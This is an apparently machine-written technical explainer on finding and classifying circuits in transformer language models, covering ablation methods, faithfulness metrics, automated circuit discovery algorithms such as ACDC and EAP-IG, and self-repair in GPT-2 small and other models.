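# Classifying circuits in transformers by ablation and graph structure

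## What is a circuit in a transformer, and in what ways can circuits be classified?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as repeating a phrase or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Training, rather than a programmer, produces these algorithms, and it leaves them encoded in a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. Most circuit research today concerns transformers, the design behind almost all current language models.

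Researchers classify circuits using evidence from ablation and graph structure. Ablation means replacing the output of some part of the model with an uninformative value and seeing what changes. Graph structure is the pattern of connections among the parts. Both require describing the model as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector at every token position, called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

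Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks read from and write to the residual stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time, while an attention head moves information between positions. The head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point, and attends more to positions whose keys match the query better. It then transforms the value vectors from the positions it attends to and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

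Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the input to any component is the sum of the original token encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. Each term in the sum has a known source, so it makes sense to draw an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later one's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which connect the two components directly even if many layers lie between them. Information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph is directed and has no cycles.

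The graph of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the circuit literature, has 158 nodes. These are the input encoding, the final output, and the 12 heads and one MLP block in each of the model's 12 layers. A head in layer *l*, counting from zero, can read from the input encoding and from the 13 components of each earlier layer, so it has 1 + 13*l* incoming edges. Summing the incoming edges of all the heads, the MLP blocks and the output gives 11,611 edges. Many researchers count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, which raises the total to 32,491.

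Nearly all of those edges exist only because the architecture allows them. A circuit is the part of the graph that remains after removing the nodes and edges that a given behaviour does not use. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a circuit C as a subgraph of M, the graph of the whole model, that is responsible for some behaviour.

Heads and MLP blocks are convenient nodes because the architecture already separates them, but the model's computation may not divide along the same lines. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. If the nodes are neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks, the graph becomes much larger and some nodes still have more than one function. If the nodes are learned features,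 which a second trained model extracts from the activations, each node is usually easier to name, but the graph describes an approximation of the model.

For some years most of the field preferred features to neurons, but that preference is now in dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the others. Their co-author Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence that neurons mix several roles.

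### Induction, a circuit of two heads

The simplest circuit worth knowing completes repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" appeared earlier in a passage, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just met "D" again. It should predict "urs". Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two layers manage this as follows:

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and adds a record to the stream there: the token before this one was "D".
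2. At the second "D", an induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys contain the record from step 1, so the best match is the position of "urs".
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "urs".

The circuit depends on the edge between the two heads. Elhage and colleagues call this connection K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head through its keys; Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. A one-layer model has no such edge, so it can copy earlier tokens only according to general statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. The two-head circuit can look up what followed the current token earlier in the same text. To test this, the researchers fed the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Ordinary language statistics are useless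 on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

They also measured the strength of an edge from the weights alone. For K-composition from head 1 to head 2 the measure is

‖W_QK(2) · W_OV(1)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(2)‖ · ‖W_OV(1)‖ )

Here W_OV is the matrix that determines what a head writes, W_QK is the matrix that determines where it attends, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size. The score subtracts the value that random matrices of the same shape would produce, which is a simple null model. Computing it requires no text, and it shows that one head *could* read what another writes. Ablation on real prompts shows whether it does so for a particular behaviour. An edge can be strong by one measure and weak by the other.

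### Indirect object identification

The second, larger circuit comes from Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56.

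The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", and END is the last token of the prompt.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token Heads | the token after S1 | Copy information about S1 one position forward |
| Induction Heads | S2 | Use that copied information to produce the same duplicate signal by another route |
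| S-Inhibition Heads | END | Read the signal at S2 and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | END | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | END | Push against whichever name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | END | Copy the name only if the regular Name Mover Heads are missing |

Information about the repeated name passes through at most four of these classes on its way to the prediction. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads detect the repetition directly, while the Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads detect it through the mechanism described in the last section. At the end of the prompt, the S-Inhibition Heads read this signal and write it into the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" instead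 and copy that name into the prediction.

The evidence for these labels varies in kind, but it is fairly strong for the heads nearest the output. Wang and colleagues tested whether the three Name Mover Heads copy names in general by feeding a name through each head's output matrix and checking which tokens it promoted. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On the reverse test, which checks whether a head suppresses the name, the two Negative Name Mover Heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. It is less clear why training would produce heads that work against the model's answer. The researchers speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, limiting the penalty when it is confidently wrong.

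The circuit includes only attention heads and leaves out the MLP blocks, which run as normal. Knocking out any one MLP block after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of those blocks together destroyed the behaviour. So the 26-head circuit describes how information about names moves, but an unknown share of the processing happens outside it. The circuit did much better than a simpler one on the researchers' own tests and failed the hardest of them.

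This work dates from 2022 and studies a model that is tiny by present standards. It remains a reference point because so many people have since analyzed the same circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and IOI because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, and a one-token answer is easy to score. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The gap from the earlier 99.3% probably reflects the scoring, since the earlier figure only required the model to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

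### How good is a proposed circuit?

Anyone can draw a subgraph and call it a circuit, so the field needs ways of checking. Let F(X) be the average score on the task, for instance the logit difference, when the parts in X run normally and everything outside X is ablated. F(M) is then the score of the intact model, F(∅) the score with everything ablated, and F(M∖C) the score of the model with the circuit taken out. The two main quantities are

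faithfulness = ( F(C) − F(∅) ) / ( F(M) − F(∅) )

completeness = ( F(M) − F(M∖C) ) / ( F(M) − F(∅) )

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces alone. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. For example, the intact model scores 3.56 on IOI. If the fully ablated model scored 0, a proposed circuit scored 3.00 alone, and the rest of the model scored 0.90 without the circuit, faithfulness would be 0.84 and completeness 0.75. The remaining 25% of the behaviour would suggest that something outside the circuit can also produce it.

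The target for faithfulness is 1, and a higher score is no better. A circuit that omits the Negative Name Mover Heads may well score above the full model, but only because it lacks a part that the model uses.

Definitions vary between papers, and some report the plain gap F(M) − F(C) instead of a ratio. A stricter form of completeness removes the same subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the model, and requires F(C∖K) and F(M∖K) to stay close for every K. This catches circuits that match the model only when nothing has been removed. All of these measures also depend on whether an ablated part is replaced with zero, an average, or an activation from another prompt.

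The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so a third quantity has to reward smallness:

sparsity = 1 − |C| / |M|

where the bars count nodes or edges. The unit matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues treat a head at one token position as a node, and on that count their circuit takes up 1.1% of the model's attention nodes, a sparsity of 0.989. Count whole heads and it takes up 26 of 144, or 18%, and the sparsity falls to 0.82. They also ask for minimality, meaning that the circuit should contain no node irrelevant to the task.

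### Describing the wiring

Unlike faithfulness and completeness, which measure what a circuit does, a set of measures borrowed from network science describes only how its parts connect. For example, a circuit might have five components, A to E, with five edges: A→B, A→C, B→C, C→D and C→E.

Density is the share of possible edges that are present. Five nodes in a graph without cycles can have at most 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 edges, so the density here is 0.5. (Software for general directed graphs often allows edges in both directions, divides by 20 and reports 0.25.)

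Path length is the number of edges on a path from one node to another. The shortest path from A to D goes through C and has length 2, while the longest goes through B and C and has length 3. The average shortest path length is 13/9, or about 1.4, over the nine pairs in which one node can reach the other.

A node's clustering is the fraction of its neighbour pairs that are connected, usually ignoring edge direction. Node C has four neighbours, which form six pairs. Only one pair, A and B, is connected, so C's clustering is 1/6. Node A has two neighbours, B and C, which are connected, so its clustering is 1.

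A hub is a node with many more connections than most. C is a hub because it touches four of the five edges, and every route to D or E passes through it. Convention determines how many connections make a hub and whether to count edges or add up their strengths.

Researchers don't classify circuits from the architecture alone, because it connects almost every pair of components. GPT-2 small's graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 of the 12,403 edges possible without cycles, a density of 94%. The only missing edges are those between heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. Every model of this design looks almost identical until researchers weight or prune the edges, and their pruning rule affects every later measurement.

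Papers often call these patterns the "topology" of a circuit. In circuit research, the word nearly always means graph structure. This differs from topology in mathematics, which studies properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces or holes in a shape. Some researchers also apply mathematical topology to neural networks, for instance by looking for holes in a cloud of activations.

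### Four bases for a classification

There is no standard taxonomy of circuits, but the literature offers four bases on which one could classify them. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps (decomposing the network, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions), none of which sorts circuits into kinds.

The oldest way to classify circuits is by the role of their parts. The standard example is the seven classes of heads in the IOI circuit, which group heads that attend to similar places and write similar things. These labels are useful, but they summarise behaviour on one family of prompts. Induction heads were named for continuing repeated text, but in the IOI circuit they help signal that a name is a duplicate. Wang and colleagues concluded that a component's main function does not always describe everything it does.

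A second way to classify circuits is by the logical dependence among their parts. When several inputs meet at a component, it may need all of them (an AND gate), need any one of them (an OR gate), or sum their contributions (an ADDER). The S-Inhibition Heads receive the duplicate signal from both the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads. The diagram does not show whether they need both sources, need only one, or sum the two, so this has to be determined by experiment.

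Circuits also differ in how many of the model's components produce the behaviour and in whether those components serve other tasks. One property doesn't determine the other, since a circuit might consist of three heads that the model uses for many tasks, or of three hundred components that it uses for only one.

The remaining way to classify circuits is by their wiring pattern, meaning whether a circuit is a chain or a fan, whether it has hubs, which small motifs recur, and whether its nodes fall into communities. One can compute a graph's wiring pattern before interpreting its nodes, which is useful when there are thousands of them.

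The four ways of classifying circuits may not agree, so an easy measurement of wiring may not be able to replace laborious experiments. Suppose components X and Y both feed Z, and the circuit scores 1 when both are running. Ablating X lowers the score to 0 if Z is an AND gate, leaves it at 1 if Z is an OR gate, and lowers it to 0.5 if Z is an ADDER with equal shares. The graph has the same three nodes and two edges in each case, with the same density, path lengths and clustering. Wiring alone therefore cannot determine logical dependence, though it might still correlate with it in real models. Calling two circuits "the same type" means little without specifying the basis for classification.

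### Who pursues this work now

Two of the laboratories that did most to develop circuit analysis have made it a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems with a measurable benefit for safety. One obstacle they list is self-repair, in which a model compensates for an ablated part and so makes the result of the experiment harder to interpret. They still regard ambitious reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. Goodfire, the company behind the recent neuron studies,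 is moving in the opposite direction. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

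## How are circuits found, and how much does the choice of ablation decide?

Researchers find circuits by ablation. To ablate an attention head, they have to replace its output with another vector, because later components still require one as input. The choice of vector affects which parts of the transformer look important.

### What to put in place of an ablated part

Five replacements are common.

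| Ablation | Value inserted | What the result measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The loss of everything the part supplies, including whatever is the same on every prompt | Zero may be nothing like the part's normal output |
| Mean | The part's average output over a set of prompts | The loss of whatever varies across those prompts | The average may lie far from every real output |
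| Resample | The part's output on another prompt, picked at random from the same task | The same loss, with a real output in place of an average | The inserted output carries specific, false information |
| Counterfactual | The part's output on a matched prompt that differs only in the detail under study | The loss of that detail | The matched prompt can leak useful information, and some tasks have no natural match |
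| Optimal | The single constant vector that does the least damage, found by training | The loss of the part's information about the prompt, with few side effects | It takes extra training, and the constant may still mislead the model a little |

(Many papers say "resample ablation" for the counterfactual kind as well.)

The choice between zero ablation and other kinds of ablation depends partly on how the task is defined. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so a head that helps the model predict that a name comes next makes the same contribution on every prompt. Mean ablation preserves that contribution, while zero ablation removes it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore recommends zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it is meant to include only the choice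 between names.

Zero and mean ablation can both put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for mean ablation. If the outputs lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, where no real output lies.

Replacing a part's output with a real output from another prompt can also mislead. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the part carried about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing introduces false information. If a head's new output comes from a prompt about Anna and Tom, later components may process the text as if Anna were in it, while other heads still carry information about Mary and John. Training may never have produced that mixture, and a bad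 prediction is then weak evidence about what the head normally does.

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing low. It replaces the output of part A with the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its output when the vector a replaces A's output, L measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over prompts. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the current one. By definition, no other replacement that ignores the current prompt does less damage on average. Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

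For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, at least two-thirds of the damage under the standard methods came from the replacement rather than the loss of information.

Li and Janson also ranked the components by damage and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal. Zero ablation can evidently rank the same heads rather differently. These correlations measure agreement between methods, not agreement with a known answer. A counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original, so it can preserve information that a strict ablation would remove.

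Results from a 2025 follow-up, *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), were less favourable to optimal ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran one discovery method with three kinds of ablation. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a random circuit gets 0.75, the circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean and 0.30 with optimal. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a newer small model, the scores were nearly equal (0.15, 0.18 and 0.16). The benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way, and the researchers computed the optimal constants with a procedure that takes less computation than Li and Janson's. I think these results are more a reason to use the same ablation in the search and the test than evidence against optimal ablation.

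### Noising and denoising

Replacing an activation with one from another run goes by the name of activation patching. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal IOI prompt about Mary and John, and the experimenter stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt without the crucial clue. For instance, a third name such as "Sally" replaces the second "John". Neither "Mary" nor "John" now appears twice, so the model has little reason to prefer one over the other.
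3. In the patched run, the model processes one of these prompts again, but the experimenter swaps in a chosen part's activation from the other run.

Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the activation of one part with its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls towards zero, the model needed that part. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the part's clean activation. If the logit difference rises, that activation is enough to restore some of the behaviour. The two tests can give different results for the same part, depending on how it combines with others, as the next section explains.

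The direction of patching also matters when testing a whole circuit. One can restore all the circuit's components in a corrupted run, or corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run. Miller and colleagues point out that in the first procedure, a restored component's output reaches every later component, including those outside the circuit.

Closing such leaks requires working with edges. Ablating a component changes what all later components read from it. Ablating an edge changes what only one of them reads. For example, an experimenter can corrupt what the S-Inhibition Heads receive from a Duplicate Token Head and leave that head's other connections alone. In Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the input to component v becomes

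Σ over u of [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ]

where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't, z_u is u's output in the current run, and z′_u is its output in the corrupted run. With every i_uv at 1 this is the normal model on the clean prompt, and with every i_uv at 0 it is equivalent to the corrupted run. Some studies select individual edges but then leave all of a selected component's outgoing edges intact during the test, which inflates the score, as a later section explains.

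Ablating edges shows a circuit in more detail than ablating nodes, but it takes more tests. Even GPT-2 small has far too many edges to test by hand, so researchers have automated the search in three main ways.

### Greedy pruning: ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) copies the way people trace circuits by hand, from the output back to the input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

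KL(P‖Q) = Σ over tokens t of P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

The KL divergence between the full model's prediction P and the pruned graph's prediction Q is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as Q gives low probability to tokens that are likely under P. The algorithm averages this divergence over many prompts.

The algorithm begins with the full graph G as the current graph H. It visits the nodes in order from output to input, and at each node it tries the incoming edges one by one. It removes an edge for good if

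KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Each removed edge carries its corrupted activation from then on.

Take a graph with four edges, in which the input feeds components A and B and both feed the output. Suppose that A does nearly all the work and that τ is 0.05. With invented numbers, the search goes like this:

| Edge tried | KL without it | Increase | Decision |
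|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.03 | 0.03 | Remove |
| A → output | 0.93 | 0.90 | Keep |
| Input → B | 0.03 | 0.00 | Remove |
| Input → A | 0.93 | 0.90 | Keep |

The circuit is input → A → output, with a final KL of 0.03. The third step doesn't increase the KL because B has already lost its route to the output. The size of the circuit depends on the threshold τ. With τ at 0.02, the search would have kept B's edge to the output, then B's edge from the input, and so the whole graph.

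The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the circuit it finds. If A and B were each sufficient alone, removing whichever was tested first would have almost no effect, and the other would then be indispensable, so ACDC would return a different circuit for each order. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change the result in one of their experiments.

The rule limits only the size of each increase in KL, so small increases add up. For Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.00063 and got a circuit with a KL of 0.50, nearly 800 times the threshold.

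ACDC did well on its early tests. In one, the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. But the results were sensitive to the metric and the corrupted prompts, and the method is slow because each edge needs its own run of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that finding a single circuit in a model with a billion parameters took up to 3.5 hours.

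### Gradient estimates: EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, then make a single backward pass to get the gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss L (for instance, the negative of the logit difference) changes as an activation changes. The score of the edge from u to v is

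(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

which is the change in u's output times the slope of the loss at v's input. The researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute value and keep the top k.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean and corrupted activations, which it usually doesn't. On a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates matched the true patching effects poorly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Even so, EAP recovered the manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Its ranking of edges can be useful even if its estimated effect sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

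EAP fails more badly where the slope of the loss is zero. Suppose the loss is L = max(0, 1 − a), where the activation a is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the slope at a = 2 is zero, so EAP's score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, as if the edge had no effect. KL divergence can't serve as the loss for EAP for the same reason, because it is at its minimum on the unaltered model and every gradient there is zero.

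EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. In the example, five evenly spaced points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so it averages −0.4. The score is then −2 × −0.4 = 0.8, close to the true value of 1. In a transformer, EAP-IG blends the two prompts' token embeddings and computes the gradients for each blend. Five blends are usually enough, so the method takes only a few times as much compute as EAP.

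On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though exact activation patching sometimes beat both. Hanna and colleagues also selected edges by greedy search rather than taking the top k, because this gave more faithful circuits. They then deleted every node that lacked an incoming or an outgoing edge.

### Learned masks: Edge Pruning

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if the rest of the model were intact. A circuit leaves out nearly all of the model, so an edge may matter more or less there than its score suggests. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the edges together by training:

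1. They freeze the model's weights and store each component's output separately instead of summing the outputs in the residual stream. Every later component can then receive its own mixture.
2. They give each edge a mask between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its clean activation, at 0 its corrupted one, and at 0.7 a blend of 70% clean and 30% corrupted.
3. They adjust the masks by gradient descent to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's in KL divergence, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target.
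4. They round each mask to 0 or 1, which gives the circuit.

Edge Pruning uses a second set of masks, which can switch off whole components, because the search had trouble reaching very sparse circuits without them. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, it matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges and is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. In that model, it found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges, roughly 1,500, that matched the full model on a logic task. The method uses a lot of memory because the computer has to hold every component's output separately.

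### How far the scores move

Before 2024, most papers reported faithfulness as a single number. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that this number depends on: the size of the parts, whether to ablate components or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the ablation, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven well-known studies, and no two matched on all six.

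They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated components at specific token positions and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than at specific ones. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

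The faithfulness score also depended on how it was averaged over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. On the real data, the second method also produced substantially higher scores. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

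Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit itself depends on the ablation, not just how faithful a circuit appears. Their example uses Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so how the model works is known in advance. One such program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". In the compiled model, an edge from the input to an attention head supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but substituting another prompt's activations leaves it unchanged, so under that ablation the edge doesn't belong. Conmy and colleagues had searched for circuits using another prompt's activations but scored the results against the zero-ablation circuit, which made ACDC and two other algorithms look bad. When Miller and colleagues used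 the same ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which different combinations of ablation and metric picked out different, incomplete subsets of the IOI heads. In their own experiments, Bayat Makou's group used ACDC with counterfactual ablation to find circuits in five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a short sequence of random words reappears later in the prompt and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. Tested with counterfactual ablation, the circuits averaged between 42% and 96% accuracy, depending on the model. The same circuits averaged between 14% and 68% with mean ablation, and those in the three largest models fell to near chance with zero ablation. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was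 used.

### Which method finds the best circuits?

MIB is the main attempt at a standard comparison. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. To avoid rewarding one lucky choice of size, Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Their circuit–model distance (CMD) is

CMD = ∫ from 0 to 1 of |1 − f(k)| dk

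where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the edges. Zero is best. A companion score rewards only parts that improve performance.

EAP-IG performed best on average. Its CMD on IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four language models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits. Plain EAP and a learned-mask method remained competitive, but the learned-mask method needed too much memory for the larger models. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they could run the exact method on too few examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of patching many edges together.

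Later work builds on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on an open competition based on MIB, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, a modified backward pass, as a drop-in replacement for the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG.

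Bayat Makou and colleagues got a very different result for EAP-IG. On their copying task, they ranked the edges by EAP-IG score and kept as many as ACDC had kept. In the four models with 160 million parameters or more, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

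These results do not contradict each other, because the comparisons differ in at least four ways. The simplest difference is that MIB's published baselines do not include ACDC, so EAP-IG's lead on MIB is over methods other than ACDC.

Circuit size is another difference. CMD weights every percentage point of size equally, so circuits with under 5% of the edges account for only about 5% of the score. By MIB's formula, a method that recovered nothing at 2% of the edges or below and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.034, roughly what EAP-IG scores on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method can therefore have an excellent CMD even if its small circuits are useless. ACDC's circuits in the copying study had on average 2.8% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B and 4.4% in Pythia-410M, sizes at which performance has little effect on CMD. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in Pythia-160M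 the circuits had about 12% of the edges and EAP-IG still reached only 15% accuracy.

The studies also score the output differently. MIB compares the logit of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues count a success only if the correct word beats every other token in the vocabulary. Their test is stricter, because an ablated model can easily score "Mary" above "John" while scoring "the" above both.

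Finally, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose edges by keeping those with the highest scores, and they warn that such a set may not form a connected circuit. A high-scoring edge contributes nothing if the search has discarded every path leading to it. Hanna and colleagues, who invented EAP-IG, used a greedy search instead because it gave more faithful circuits, so the copying study tested a weaker form of the method than they did. ACDC, by contrast, rechecks the damage after every removal, using the same kind of ablation as the final test.

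I suspect that the selection rule and the stricter score explain much of the gap, but settling this would require running EAP-IG with greedy selection on the copying task and ACDC on MIB. Small circuits matter most for classification, because describing the shape of a circuit that contains half the model isn't useful. At small sizes, the choice of method changes the graph. The ACDC and EAP-IG circuits shared 60% of all the edges in either circuit in the smallest Pythia model, but only 28% in the largest.

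## How can ablation tell parts that work jointly from parts that back each other up?

Most circuit searches judge a part by how much removing it hurts performance, which works badly when the rest of the model compensates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, even though these heads copy the correct name into the prediction.

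### Backup heads and self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads and looked for other heads that now had a noticeable direct effect on the answer. They found eight, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads. Gong and colleagues later found that removing the Name Mover Heads roughly triples the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference, from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase sustains the behaviour, they removed the Name Mover Heads again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the Name Mover Heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

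McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport a named athlete plays. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

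Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to that logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, possibly accounted for 30% of the effect. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger, even if no other head or MLP block changes its output. They concluded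 that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

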